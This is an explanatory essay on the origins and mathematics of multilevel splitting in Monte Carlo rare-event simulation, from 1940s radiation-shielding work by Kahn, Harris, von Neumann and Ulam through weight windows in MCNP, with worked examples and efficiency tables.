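# Origins of multilevel splitting: from particle transport and telecommunications to neural network failure probabilities

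## Why rare events are hard to simulate

Multilevel splitting uses computer simulation to estimate the probability of an event that almost never happens. A program simulates many random histories of a system, such as a particle moving through concrete or a queue filling and emptying. Whenever a history makes progress toward the event, the program replaces it with several copies, which continue independently. Each copy counts for less than a full history, so copying does not inflate the estimate. The technique dates from the late 1940s, when mathematicians and physicists wanted to know how much radiation gets through a shield. Engineers later applied it to telephone networks and fault-tolerant computers, and machine-learning researchers now use it on neural networks.

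Multilevel splitting is needed because the most obvious way to estimate a probability, running the model many times and counting how often the event occurs, works poorly for rare events.

### Estimating a probability by counting

Random simulation, also called the Monte Carlo method, estimates a number by playing a game of chance whose average score equals that number. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, a draft chapter written at the American research organisation RAND, explained it using the probability that two dice total three. Two of the 36 equally likely combinations total three, one-two and two-one, so the probability is 1/18. Someone who couldn't calculate this could instead throw the dice N times, count the number n of totals of three, and use n/N as the estimate. A computer can do the same thing with random numbers in place of dice, even for a model with thousands of interacting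 parts that nobody can solve on paper.

Crude simulation runs the model unchanged N times and estimates the event's probability p as the fraction of runs in which the event occurs. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would approach p. Each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected score of a run is p, and so is the expected average of N runs.

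Standard Monte Carlo simulation estimates an event's probability p as the fraction of runs in which the event occurs. The average of this estimate over many experiments is exactly right, but a single experiment may not give a usable answer when p is small. Suppose p is one in a million and the computing budget allows 100,000 runs. About nine times in ten, the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. In most of the remaining cases, it occurs once and the estimate is one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) points out that when the event never occurs, the confidence interval (a range meant to contain the true value with some stated reliability) runs from zero to zero, which taken at face value means the event is certainly impossible.

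### How many runs are enough

For rare events, the useful measure of an estimate's scatter is its *relative error*, the standard deviation divided by the probability p being estimated. A standard deviation of 0.001 is excellent if p is 0.3 but worthless if p is 10⁻⁶.

For crude simulation it takes a few lines to work out. A single run scores 1 or 0, and squaring leaves both numbers unchanged, so the average squared score is p, the same as the average score. The variance, which is the average of the square minus the square of the average, is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. Taking the square root gives the standard deviation, and dividing by p gives

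relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

The last step uses the fact that 1 − p is almost 1 when p is small. Np is the expected number of times the event occurs in N runs, so the precision depends on the number of occurrences, however many runs that takes. A hundred occurrences give a relative error of about 10%, and ten thousand give about 1%.

Estimating a probability of p = 10⁻⁶ to a modest precision, with a relative error of 10%, requires an expected Np = 100 occurrences of the event. Because the event occurs on average once in a million runs, this takes N = 10⁸ runs. At one second per run, that is more than three years of computing.

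In *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017) estimate that a harder case, p = 10⁻⁸, needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ runs for a 10% error. The formula above gives 10¹⁰, but they define relative error more strictly, using the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. This is 1.96 standard deviations, so it requires nearly four times as many runs. Probabilities this small are common in engineering. Barton and colleagues mention rules that may require a commuter aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure to stay below 10⁻⁹ per flight, and radiation shields that should let a neutron through with a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰.

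Adding computing power is a poor remedy. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Hammersley and Morton (1956), in *A new Monte Carlo technique*, observed that a thousandfold cut would be "beyond the resources of even electronic computers". Computers are much faster now, but each tenfold drop in the probability still requires about ten times as many runs to keep the same relative error.

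### Reaching the event in stages

Many rare events happen through a sequence of less rare ones. To total three with two dice thrown one after the other, the first die must show a one or a two, which has probability 1/3. The second must then show the number that completes the total, which has probability 1/6. The probability of totaling three is therefore 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18.

The general version uses *nested* events A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened, with the rare event itself as Aₖ. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, use the example of a queue that starts empty and, very occasionally, grows to some great length before it empties again. There A₁ might be the event that the queue reaches ten customers before emptying, A₂ that it reaches twenty, and so on up to the length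 of interest. Since A₂ cannot happen without A₁, the probability of A₂ is P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁), where the upright bar means "given that". Applying the same step again and again gives

P(Aₖ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₖ | Aₖ₋₁).

The factors on the right are *conditional probabilities*, and with enough stages none of them needs to be small. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a conditional probability of 1/10. By the formula above, estimating a probability of 1/10 with a relative error of 10% takes only 900 runs.

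Estimating the sixth factor requires histories that have passed the first five stages, and crude simulation produces one of those in every 100,000 runs. Splitting makes up the shortage by copying the histories that progress. When a history crosses the first threshold (when the queue reaches ten customers, say), the program saves its state and starts, for example, ten copies from it. The copies begin identical but soon diverge because each draws fresh random numbers. About one of the ten reaches the second threshold, and the program copies that one in turn. The number of surviving histories therefore stays roughly constant up to the rare event, instead of shrinking tenfold at each stage as it would under crude simulation.

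Each history carries a *weight*, a number that multiplies its contribution to the final count, because counting every copy as a full history would give far too high an answer. Kahn and Mann give the rule for particles: a particle that splits into n parts gives each part 1/n of its weight. An original history has weight 1, its ten copies have weight 1/10 each, and after five rounds of copying a history that reaches the rare event adds 10⁻⁵ to the count. A split leaves the total weight unchanged, so the average answer stays the same and the estimate remains unbiased. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives a short proof that this holds even though each stage depends on which states the previous one reached.

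Suppose that every history crossing a threshold has the same one-in-ten chance of reaching the next, whatever its state when it crosses. Under that assumption, L'Ecuyer and colleagues derive a formula in which the squared relative errors of the stages add up. One stage with probability 1/10 contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N, where N is now the initial number of histories. Six stages contribute 54/N. A relative error of 10% means a squared relative error of 0.01, so N must be 5,400. With about 5,400 histories in each of the six stages, the whole calculation takes about 32,400 short stretches of simulation, compared with a hundred million runs for crude simulation.

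The advantage of splitting grows as the event gets rarer. For p = 10⁻¹², the same arithmetic gives twelve stages, 10,800 starting histories and about 130,000 stretches, compared with 10¹⁴ crude runs. Doubling the exponent quadruples the work of splitting. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved a similar result for a later variant that chooses its thresholds as it runs. For small p, the variant's work grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of p, while the work of crude simulation grows as 1/p.

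These figures are a best case. In most real systems, some histories cross a threshold in a state much more likely to lead to the rare event than others. Copies of one history also share a past, so ten copies give less information than ten histories that reached the threshold separately. Users can rarely place the thresholds so that every stage has the same probability. L'Ecuyer and colleagues call their simplified setting unrealistic and offer it as a guide to the order of magnitude.

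### Counting the cost as well as the variance

The comparison above is between amounts of work because comparing variances alone would be misleading. One starting history in a splitting simulation can require a great deal of computing.

Suppose the six-stage example used a hundred copies at each threshold instead of ten. On average, ten of the hundred would reach the next threshold and each would be split into a hundred more, so the population would grow tenfold at every stage. The table shows the results for one starting history, still assuming a one-in-ten chance at each stage. The row with a single "copy" is crude simulation, in which a history that crosses a threshold continues without being split.

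| Histories continuing from each crossing | Squared relative error | Average stretches simulated | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude simulation) | 999,999 | 1.11 | 1.11 million |
| 10 | 54 | 6 | 324 |
| 100 | 10 | 111,111 | 1.11 million |

Using a hundred copies gives the lowest error in the table, about five times lower than using ten. But it takes over 18,000 times as much simulation. Once that extra work is counted, the hundred-copy scheme is no better than crude simulation, because following so many closely related histories cancels all the benefit of splitting.

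The product in the last column is proportional to what Glasserman and colleagues call the *work-normalized variance*, which is the variance of an estimator multiplied by the expected computing effort per run. The variance is multiplied by the effort because a fixed computing budget allows fewer runs of a method that needs more computation per run. If a run has variance V and takes effort c, a budget of C allows C/c runs, and averaging them leaves a variance of Vc/C. For the same budget, the method with the smallest Vc therefore gives the most precise answer.

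Hammersley and Morton took the efficiency of a simulation to be inversely proportional to variance times labour. They reported an example in which they cut the variance by a factor of four million for sixteen times the labour, a net gain in efficiency of 250,000 times. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, later supported the rule with a limit theorem for large computing budgets. Kahn and Mann illustrate how to reduce labour with the example of estimating the probability that two dice total three. If the first die shows three or more, the total can't be three, so the second die need not be thrown. Skipping it saves a third of the tosses without changing the estimate or its variance.

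Effort per run can be hard to determine, though. In the table, every stretch of simulation counts as equal effort, but a queue that grows to fifty customers and then fails to reach sixty may take a long time to empty, and the program usually has to simulate it until it is empty. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that the later stages can therefore take considerably more computation than the early ones.

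### The main alternative

*Importance sampling* simulates the system with altered probabilities that make the rare event common. It then weights each outcome by its true probability divided by its altered probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

Kahn and Mann illustrate importance sampling with two dice loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6. A total of three is then four times as likely, so each such throw is given a weight of 1/4, and the relative error falls by slightly more than half for the same number of throws. Well-chosen probabilities can improve dramatically on crude simulation, but Glasserman and colleagues warn that badly chosen ones can give worse results. Finding good ones usually requires a fair understanding of how the rare event comes about, which can be very difficult to work out for a complicated model.

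Splitting does not change the system's probabilities. The program chooses how much computation to give a simulated history based on where that history has gone so far. Kahn and Mann recommend this approach when the random behaviour comes from a complicated procedure that is hard to bias toward the desired event. The user still has to know what counts as progress toward the event and how many copies to make for each step of progress.

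Kahn and Harris described splitting for particles passing through shields. Telecommunications engineers developed a version called RESTART to estimate how often queues of calls and data overflow, and reliability analysts adapted the idea to systems that rarely break down. The newest task is to estimate how often a neural network fails. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) try to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

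## Splitting a particle on its way through a shield

According to Kahn and Mann, splitting first came up in problems of particle diffusion, where neutrons or gamma rays wander at random through matter. One of the most important was finding what fraction of the particles entering a shield penetrate it. A particle collides with one atom after another until the shield absorbs it, it bounces back out, or it emerges on the far side. Eckhardt (1987), in a history of the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos, notes that typically only one neutron in many thousands gets through.

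### The shielding problem in the 1940s

A computer can follow a particle through a shield by making a series of random choices. Eckhardt explains that the program chooses how far the particle flies before its next collision by drawing a random number x between 0 and 1 and taking −ln x, measured in units of the average distance between collisions. This makes short flights more common than long ones, in the proportion that physicists observe. The program then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible outcome of the collision, such as scattering or absorption, with each piece's length equal to the outcome's probability. It draws another random number and selects the outcome whose piece contains that number. If the particle scatters, further random numbers set its new direction and speed, and the next flight begins.

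Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, was applying this kind of sampling to shields by 1948. His *Particle histories for plane slabs* (Kahn, 1948) reported preliminary work on a compromise between simulating many simple histories and simulating fewer, more elaborate ones. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (Andral, 2022) lists more than a dozen scientists who worked on thick shields, including the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Hans Bethe.

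RAND and the US National Bureau of Standards sponsored a symposium on the Monte Carlo method in Los Angeles from June 29 to July 1, 1949. The proceedings, *Monte Carlo method*, edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond (1951), include a four-page paper by Kahn and the RAND mathematician Theodore Harris, *Estimation of Particle Transmission by Random Sampling*. Later authors usually cite this paper for splitting.

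### Splitting at the borders

The method needs a division of the shield into regions, some more important than others. In a plain slab the regions can be layers, and the deeper layers are the more important ones because a particle there has a better chance of getting through. Glasserman and colleagues quote the rule from Kahn and Harris's paper: a particle that passes into a more important region becomes two particles, each with half the weight, and each "is treated independently from then on". The whole calculation goes like this:

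1. Start a source particle at the near face of the shield with weight 1.
2. Simulate its flights and collisions with their true probabilities.
3. If it crosses into a more important region, replace it with two particles that have the same position, direction and energy and half the weight each.
4. Continue each of the two with its own random numbers, and apply the same rule at every later border.
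5. When no particles are left in the shield, add up the weights of those that emerged on the far side. This total is the score of the source particle.
6. Repeat with many source particles. The average score is the estimate of the fraction transmitted.

A particle that has crossed three borders before it emerges, for example, adds 1/8 to the score.

A simulated particle is easy to copy because a few numbers describe it completely. In von Neumann's 1947 plan for simulating neutrons inside a bomb, a single punched card would hold everything about a neutron: the zone it was in, its distance from the centre, whether it was moving inward or outward, its velocity and the time. Duplicating the card would create a second neutron in the same state.

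A neutron in a real shield can cross a border, scatter back over it and then cross it again. Glasserman and colleagues report that Kahn and Harris mention both splitting a particle at every forward crossing and splitting it only when it gets further than ever before. The first rule only requires the program to compare the region the particle has left with the one it has entered, but a neutron that keeps recrossing a border splits into ever lighter fragments that are no deeper in the shield. The second rule avoids this, but the program has to store the furthest border that each particle or its ancestors have reached.

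### Why the average stays right

Both rules give an unbiased estimate, and the same short argument proves it for each. Let h be the probability that a particle in a given state eventually gets through the shield if it carries on without splitting. This probability is larger for a particle deep in the shield and heading forward than for a shallow one heading back. The values of h are unknown, but they are needed only for the proof, not to run the program.

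At any moment during the calculation, we define S as the weight that has already emerged on the far side plus the sum of w × h over all particles still in the shield, where w is a particle's weight. The calculation starts with one particle of weight 1, whose h is the transmission probability p being estimated, so S = p. After that, three kinds of event can change the particles.

- **A flight or collision.** The value of h before a random event is the average of its values after the event. If a neutron has an even chance of absorption (after which h is 0) or of scattering into a state with h = 0.2, then its h beforehand was 0.1. The event may push S up or down but leaves its average the same.
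- **A split.** Before the split the particle contributes wh. Afterward the two copies contribute wh/2 each, which makes wh again, so S does not change at all.
- **An exit.** For a particle that emerges on the far side h has become 1, so its whole weight moves into the emerged total. For one that bounces back out h is 0.

When no particles are left, S equals the emerged weight, which is the score. No event changed the average of S, so the average score is p.

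The argument holds wherever the borders are, so badly placed borders waste computing time but do not bias the answer. It also holds for three or ten copies, as long as their weights add up to the original weight. Whether the copies move independently affects only the variance. If both copies reused the same random numbers, they would travel together and the split would achieve nothing, but the average would still be right.

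The proof does require that the decision to split depend on what has happened so far, not on what the copies will do next. A program that simulated several continuations and kept only the ones that got through would overestimate the transmission.

### Russian roulette

Splitting puts more work into promising particles, while its counterpart, Russian roulette, puts less into unpromising ones. Kahn and Mann's dice player, who skips the second throw if the first rules out a total of three, uses an extreme form of Russian roulette that drops every unpromising case.

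The player can use the throws saved in this way for splitting. Suppose that whenever the first die shows a one or a two, the player throws the second die three times and counts each success as 1/3. This happens in one game out of three, so a game takes two throws on average, the same as when the player always threw both dice once. But the squared relative error for a single game falls from 17 to 7.

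Killing every unpromising case is safe with the dice because those cases can no longer total three. But a neutron that has turned back toward the source might still turn around and get through the shield, so a program that killed all such neutrons would underestimate the transmission. Russian roulette therefore gives each one some chance of survival, say 1/4, and multiplies the weight of each survivor by four. A hundred neutrons of weight 1 become about 25 neutrons of weight 4. Kahn and Mann describe this as amalgamating particles into fewer, heavier ones.

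In the notation of the proof, a particle contributes wh to S before roulette. If it survives with probability q, it contributes (w/q)h with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages to wh, so roulette is also unbiased. However, it makes the scores more variable, because a particle of weight 1 randomly becomes either nothing or a particle of weight 4. Roulette is worthwhile only if the computing time it saves allows enough extra source particles to offset the added variability.

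Roulette also prevents a neutron that crosses the same border repeatedly from producing lighter and lighter fragments that are no deeper in the shield. Suppose the program splits a particle in two whenever it crosses forward and gives it an even chance of survival whenever it crosses back. A particle's weight then halves on every forward crossing and doubles on every backward crossing it survives, so all particles in the same layer have the same weight.

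### Who thought of it

Kahn and Mann credit von Neumann and Ulam with both the idea and the names of splitting and Russian roulette. Kahn had worked on the problem from early on and co-written the 1951 paper. His attribution deserves a lot of weight because he knew the history at first hand and had no obvious reason to credit others.

It also fits what von Neumann and Ulam were doing at the time. In remarks that Eckhardt quotes, Ulam recalled playing solitaire while recovering from an illness in 1946 and wondering how often a game could be won. He thought it might be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins than to calculate the answer. He described the idea to von Neumann, who in March 1947 sent Los Alamos a detailed plan for using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to simulate neutrons moving through a bomb.

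The first of these calculations ran in April and May 1948. The historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope reconstructed how it worked in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (2014). The program followed a set of neutrons up to a fixed moment, which the team called a census time, and punched a card for each neutron that was still active. The number of neutrons could rise or fall steeply by then, leaving too many cards to process in a reasonable time or too few for reliable results. Before the next period, people therefore duplicated or discarded cards by hand to bring the deck back to 100.

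Splitting copies some simulated particles, and roulette discards others. The ENIAC runs did both to keep the deck at a practical size. Splitting for shields also uses a particle's position to decide whether to copy it, which directs more of the computation toward the rare event. The runs make it easy to believe that von Neumann had this idea by 1948 or soon after, but they don't prove it.

Later papers still tend to cite Kahn and Harris. Glasserman and colleagues, for example, use the passage from the 1951 paper to convey the essence of the method. The paper is a reasonable source for a published description but a poor guide to who invented what. Andral points out that it uses the term "importance sampling" without mentioning the physicist Gerald Goertzel, although Kahn, at a conference in November 1949, had credited Goertzel with suggesting the name.

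### When the probabilities are hard to change

Kahn and Harris's paper covers importance sampling as well as splitting. Both methods require the user to decide which parts of the shield matter, but the program uses that decision differently in each.

With importance sampling, the program changes how the particle moves. Kahn and Mann suggest raising the probability of events that help a particle through: collisions that send it forward or take little of its energy, long flights forward, short flights back, and survival instead of absorption. The program then has to correct the particle's weight for every altered event, which is simple if the probabilities are given by formulas. But Kahn and Mann prefer splitting for complicated procedures that turn random numbers into a result without anyone having worked out how probable each result is. It is hard to know how to alter such a procedure, and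 even harder to calculate the correction.

Kahn and Mann observe that the user may still have very good estimates of how important each region is. Splitting can use these estimates without changing the procedure.

The drawback of splitting is that particles must first reach a border on their own. If the first layer of a shield stops all but one particle in a million, splitting at the layer's far border doesn't help particles get there. The user would have to find borders inside the layer that particles cross more often. Importance sampling could push particles through the layer directly.

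Either method combines well with the use of expected values, another technique from Kahn and Mann's chapter. After each collision, the program calculates the probability that the particle will fly straight out of the shield, and adds up these probabilities instead of counting the particles that emerge. On its own, this helps less with a thick shield, because few particles reach a point where they have much chance of flying straight out. Splitting or importance sampling gets more particles to such points. Kahn and Mann knew of physics and engineering problems in which each of these three techniques, used alone, had cut the effective variance by factors of up to about a million. In operations research, the study of military and industrial planning, the usual factors were between 2 and 100.

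### A slab of ten layers

To see where such gains come from, suppose a simplified shield has ten layers, and each layer a particle enters has a 1/2 probability of letting it through and otherwise absorbs it. The true transmission probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

In a crude simulation with 1,000 source particles, about one would emerge on average, and more than a third of the time none would. The formula for crude simulation gives a relative error of √(1,023/1,000), or about 101%.

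If every particle splits in two at each of the nine inner borders, the average number of particles entering each layer stays at one per source particle, because each particle has an even chance of reaching the next border and becomes two if it does. Particles that reach the tenth layer have weight 1/2⁹, or 1/512, and half of them emerge. The average score is therefore 1/2 × 1/512 = 1/1,024, the same as without splitting.

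The relative error depends on the variance of the number of particles. Let Z be the number of particles that enter some layer, all descended from one source particle. The number that pass is like the number of heads in Z coin tosses, which has variance Z/4. Each particle that passes becomes two, which doubles the number and multiplies its variance by four, giving Z. Since Z is 1 on average, each border adds 1 to the variance of the number of particles. Exactly one particle enters the first layer, so the variance starts at 0 and reaches 9 after nine borders, at the entrance to the tenth layer.

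The particles that emerge are again like the heads in a series of coin tosses, this time without doubling. For one source particle, the number that emerge has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 5/2, of which 1/4 comes from the last round of tosses and 9/4 from the earlier layers. Dividing the variance by the square of the average gives a squared relative error of 10. For 1,000 source particles, the squared relative error is 10/1,000, so the relative error is 10%.

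If each attempt by a particle to pass a layer counts as one unit of work, splitting takes an average of ten units per source particle, one for each layer. Crude simulation takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or just under two.

| | Crude simulation | Two-way splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Average number emerging, per 1,000 source particles | 1 | 500 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 1/512 |
| Relative error with 1,000 source particles | 101% | 10% |
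| Layers attempted per source particle | 2 | 10 |
| Source particles needed for a 10% error | 102,300 | 1,000 |
| Layers attempted for a 10% error | 204,000 | 10,000 |

For the same amount of computation, splitting is about 20 times as efficient as simulation without splitting. The gain is modest because a transmission probability of one in a thousand is not very small. The same calculation gives a factor of about 5,000 for a slab of 20 such layers and more than two million for 30 layers.

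Two copies per border suit this slab because each particle has an even chance of passing the next layer. More generally, Glasserman and colleagues find that if the probability p of reaching the next border is the same at every border, each particle should split into about 1/p copies.

### Copies share ancestors

In the ten-layer example, about 500 particles emerge from the slab. If they were independent, the relative error would be about 1/√500, or 4.5%. The actual error is 10%, which crude simulation achieves with about 100 successes.

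The 500 particles fall short because they descend from a small number of source particles. On average, only 139 of the 1,000 source particles have any descendants that get through, with between three and four each. Two particles that split at the ninth border have identical histories up to that point, so the second adds little information about how often a particle passes nine layers.

Treating the emerging copies as independent therefore understates the error, here by a factor of more than two. To avoid this, one can add up the weights of the copies descended from each source particle and treat the total as a single observation. The source particles are independent of each other, so the scatter among their 1,000 totals gives a sound estimate of the error.

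The problem gets worse as the slab gets thicker. In a slab of 100 such layers, 500 particles would still emerge on average, but they would descend from only about 19 source particles, and the relative error would be 32%. The copies of one source particle form a family tree, and Harris had written his doctoral thesis on branching processes, the mathematics of such trees. Glasserman and colleagues note that he and Kahn mentioned the connection in 1951 but did not pursue it.

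## Deciding how far to split in shielding calculations

Two copies per border suited the ten-layer slab, but a real shield mixes materials, and its particles differ in energy and direction, so the analyst needs another way to choose the number of copies. Splitting lowers the variance but increases computing time, and roulette does the reverse. Kahn gave a rule for balancing variance against computing time in *Applications of Monte Carlo* (1956).

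### Kahn's rule

Suppose a particle of weight w reaches a border and the program replaces it with n copies of weight w/n. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score that a particle of weight 1 would go on to make from there, and let t be the average computing time needed to follow it. Each copy then contributes a variance of (w/n)²σ², and the n copies together contribute

n × (w/n)²σ² = w²σ²/n,

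at a cost of nt. Extra copies bring diminishing returns. When n is large, one more copy removes a variance of about w²σ²/n² and takes an extra time t, so the variance removed per second is w²σ²/(n²t).

In the best arrangement, this quantity has the same value λ at every border. If it were higher at one border than at another, the analyst could lower the total variance for the same computing time by moving copies from the second border to the first. Setting w²σ²/(n²t) = λ and solving for n gives Kahn's rule:

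n = wσ/√(λt).

The number of copies should be proportional to the particle's weight times the standard deviation of its later contribution, divided by the square root of the computing time needed to follow it. If particles in one region take four times as long to follow, they should get half as many copies, other things being equal. The constant λ sets the overall amount of splitting. Variance times computing time is smallest when λ equals the variance of one source particle's score divided by the average time spent following a source particle and all its descendants.

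After the split, each copy has weight w/n, which equals √(λt)/σ. Since this does not depend on the incoming weight w, Kahn concluded that a particle's weight after splitting or roulette should depend only on its state, including its position, direction and energy. Suppose the right weight at some border is 1/4. A particle that arrives with weight 1 should split into four, one with weight 1/4 should carry on unchanged, and one with weight 1/8 should play roulette with an even chance of survival.

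For roulette, the analyst should replace σ in the formula with √(σ² + h²), where h is the average score. A killed particle scores nothing, so the added variance depends on the average squared score, σ² + h². For a particle that will probably score nothing, √(σ² + h²) is nearly equal to σ.

The rule also shows where splitting is useless. If a particle is split as it enters an empty space, the copies all fly along the same line to the far side, so splitting there only multiplies the work. It is better to split the particle when it next enters material.

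In the ten-layer slab, the rule reproduces two-way splitting exactly. A particle of weight 1 with m layers left to pass has probability h of getting through. With two-way splitting at the remaining borders, its score has a standard deviation of h√m, and following it takes m units of work. Dividing h√m by √m leaves h, so the ideal weight is inversely proportional to h. Since h doubles from one layer to the next, the weight should halve.

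### Importance and the adjoint equation

An analyst rarely knows σ and t for every state in a real shield, and usually substitutes the *importance* of a state, which is the average score that a particle of weight 1 in that state goes on to make. When the score counts transmitted particles, importance is the probability h used in the proof that splitting is unbiased. In the ten-layer slab, Kahn's rule gives weights exactly inversely proportional to importance. Elsewhere, such weights only approximate the rule, because importance leaves out differences in computing time and in the spread of scores.

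Importance obeys an equation of its own. From state x, a particle may score directly, by flying out of the shield for instance, or it may move to some other state y and score later. Therefore

h(x) = s(x) + Σ P(x→y) h(y),

where s(x) is the average direct score, P(x→y) is the probability of moving from x to y, and the sum runs over all states y. For continuous positions and energies, the sum becomes an integral.

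Physicists call this the *adjoint* of the transport equation. *Minimizing the Cost of Splitting in Monte Carlo Radiation Transport Simulation* (Juzaitis, 1980), a thesis published by Los Alamos, writes the ordinary equation in terms of collisions. The particles colliding at a point have either come straight from the source or already collided elsewhere. Both equations use the same probabilities P(x→y), but the ordinary one sums over the places a particle may have come from, while the adjoint sums over the places it may go next.

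A small example shows how the adjoint equation supplies the importances. Suppose a shield has three layers, and at each step a neutron moves one layer forward with probability 1/4, moves one layer back with probability 1/4, or is absorbed. A neutron that moves back from the first layer is lost. The three importances satisfy

h₁ = h₂/4, h₂ = (h₁ + h₃)/4, h₃ = (h₂ + 1)/4,

and the solution is h₁ = 1/56, h₂ = 4/56 and h₃ = 15/56. If neutrons start in the first layer with weight 1, their weight should be about 1/4 in the second layer and 1/15 in the third.

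The first of these importances, 1/56, is the transmission probability itself, so an analyst who could solve the adjoint equation exactly would not need to simulate anything. A rough solution is enough to guide the splitting, because errors in the importances, like badly placed borders, only waste computing time.

### The weight window

A *weight window* sets a range of allowed weights in each region. The program splits particles above the upper bound, plays roulette with particles below the lower bound, and leaves the rest alone. If each region allowed only one exact weight, the program would waste work on a neutron that wandered back and forth across a border, splitting it on each forward crossing and playing roulette with it on each return.

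In *Genesis of the Weight Window and the Weight Window Generator in MCNP*, Booth (2006) recalls devising the weight window at Los Alamos in 1978, as a graduate student. MCNP is the laboratory's program for simulating neutrons and other particles. Its exponential transform option, a form of importance sampling, lengthens flights toward the far side of a shield and shortens flights back. Users had nicknamed it a "dial an answer technique" because the result seemed to depend on the setting they chose. Booth found that the transform multiplied a particle's weight at every collision, so a few particles reached the far side with enormous weights. He saw no point in following particles of very different weights in the same place.

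The windows below are for the three-layer shield. They use the proportions Booth recommended. The upper bound is five times the lower bound, and the survival weight, which is the weight given to a particle that survives roulette, is three times the lower bound.

| Layer | Importance | Lower bound | Survival weight | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/56 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.500 |
| 2 | 4/56 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
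| 3 | 15/56 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.167 |

A neutron starts in layer 1 with weight 1, which is inside the window. When it moves to layer 2, its weight is above that layer's window, so the program splits it into the fewest copies that fit the window, two of weight 0.5. If one of these moves on to layer 3, it splits into three copies of weight 1/6, or about 0.167. If one of the three then scatters back into layer 2, its weight is inside that layer's window, so the program leaves it unchanged.

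If the neutron scatters back into layer 1 again, its weight is too low and it undergoes Russian roulette. Raising its weight to 1.5 would require a survival probability of 1/9, but Booth recommended limiting any single roulette or split to a factor of five. The neutron therefore survives with probability 1/5, and if it survives, its weight rises to 0.83.

The limit also guards against sudden large splits. Booth gives the example of a particle that streams along a narrow empty duct into a region 10,000 times as important. Splitting it into 10,000 copies would not remove the luck of getting down the duct, because all the copies share that one trip. He adds that the limit makes little difference in many problems, and that results are usually not sensitive to the exact proportions of the window.

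### A trial on 180 centimetres of concrete

In *A Sample Problem for Variance Reduction in MCNP*, Booth (1985) invented a deliberately difficult problem for comparing such techniques. Neutrons start at the bottom of a concrete cylinder 180 cm tall and 100 cm in radius, which he divided into 18 layers of 10 cm. Half start with an energy of 14 MeV (million electronvolts), a quarter with 2 MeV and the rest with energies in between. A long empty pipe leads from the top of the concrete to a detector. The results below are for the easier task of estimating how many neutrons leave the top of the concrete with more than 0.01 MeV.

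Booth measured efficiency by the *figure of merit*, 1/(R²T), where R is the relative error and T is the computing time in minutes. Doubling the figure of merit halves the time needed for a given precision. Each run in the table took about 0.6 minutes.

| Method | Source neutrons | Relative error | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude simulation | 3,919 | none got through | 0 |
| Dropping neutrons below 0.01 MeV | 13,968 | none got through | 0 |
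| The same, with two-way splitting at each border | 2,118 | 24% | 27 |
| The same, with 2.15-way splitting in the deeper layers | 1,520 | 27% | 23 |
| The same, with roulette for low-energy neutrons | 4,699 | 18% | 50 |

Booth chose two-way splitting because, without it, the number of neutrons entering each layer fell by about half from one layer to the next. To split 2.15 ways, the program makes two copies 85% of the time and three copies the other 15%, and gives each copy 1/2.15 of the original weight.

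In Booth's later runs, the estimated transmission probability was about 7 × 10⁻⁷. By the formula for crude simulation, it would take about 24 million source neutrons to match the 24% error of the first splitting run. At the speed of the second run in the table, simulating them would take about 17 hours, roughly 1,700 times as long as that splitting run.

Booth preferred the 2.15-way run, although its figure of merit was 23 and the other splitting run's was 27. With errors near 25%, he did not take that difference seriously, and the extra splitting made the number of neutrons entering each layer more even. In his experience with similar problems, an even population was close to the best arrangement. The population dies out before it crosses a very thick slab if there is too little splitting, and if there is too much, it grows from layer to layer and a single history may never finish. For example,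 if two-way splitting keeps the population constant across 18 layers, three-way splitting makes it grow by half at each of the 17 inner borders, so the last layer receives almost 1,000 times as many neutrons as the first.

### What too many copies cost

Juzaitis calculated the variance and computing time of splitting without running trial simulations. He derived equations for the average score, average squared score and average computing time per source particle in a slab with one or more splitting surfaces. He then solved them numerically to find the surface positions and splitting factors that minimise variance times computing time. His single-surface cases covered slabs 2 to 10 mean free paths thick, where a mean free path is the average distance a particle travels between collisions.

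The thesis builds on Everett and Cashwell's earlier analysis of a slab that only absorbs particles, and it includes an example of inefficient splitting in thin slabs. The purely absorbing case can be worked out by hand. In a slab one mean free path thick, 37% of particles get through. Splitting each particle that reaches the halfway point into two cuts the variance by 31%. But if each flight counts as one unit of work, splitting also raises the work per source particle from 1 to 2.2, because both copies need new flights. Variance times work therefore rises by about 50%, so the analyst would do better not to split.

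In a slab ten mean free paths thick, where one particle in 22,000 gets through, the same two-way split roughly halves variance times work. The best number of copies for a single surface is about 148, which makes the calculation 37 times as efficient as crude simulation. Using 50 or 450 copies instead would raise variance times work by only about a third, but using 22,000 would eliminate the whole gain.

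Booth likewise found a broad range of nearly optimal settings, which is why a competent user's first attempt usually achieves most of the improvement. But according to course material for FLUKA, another particle-simulation program, pushing too hard to reduce the variance can make the amount of computation "explode".

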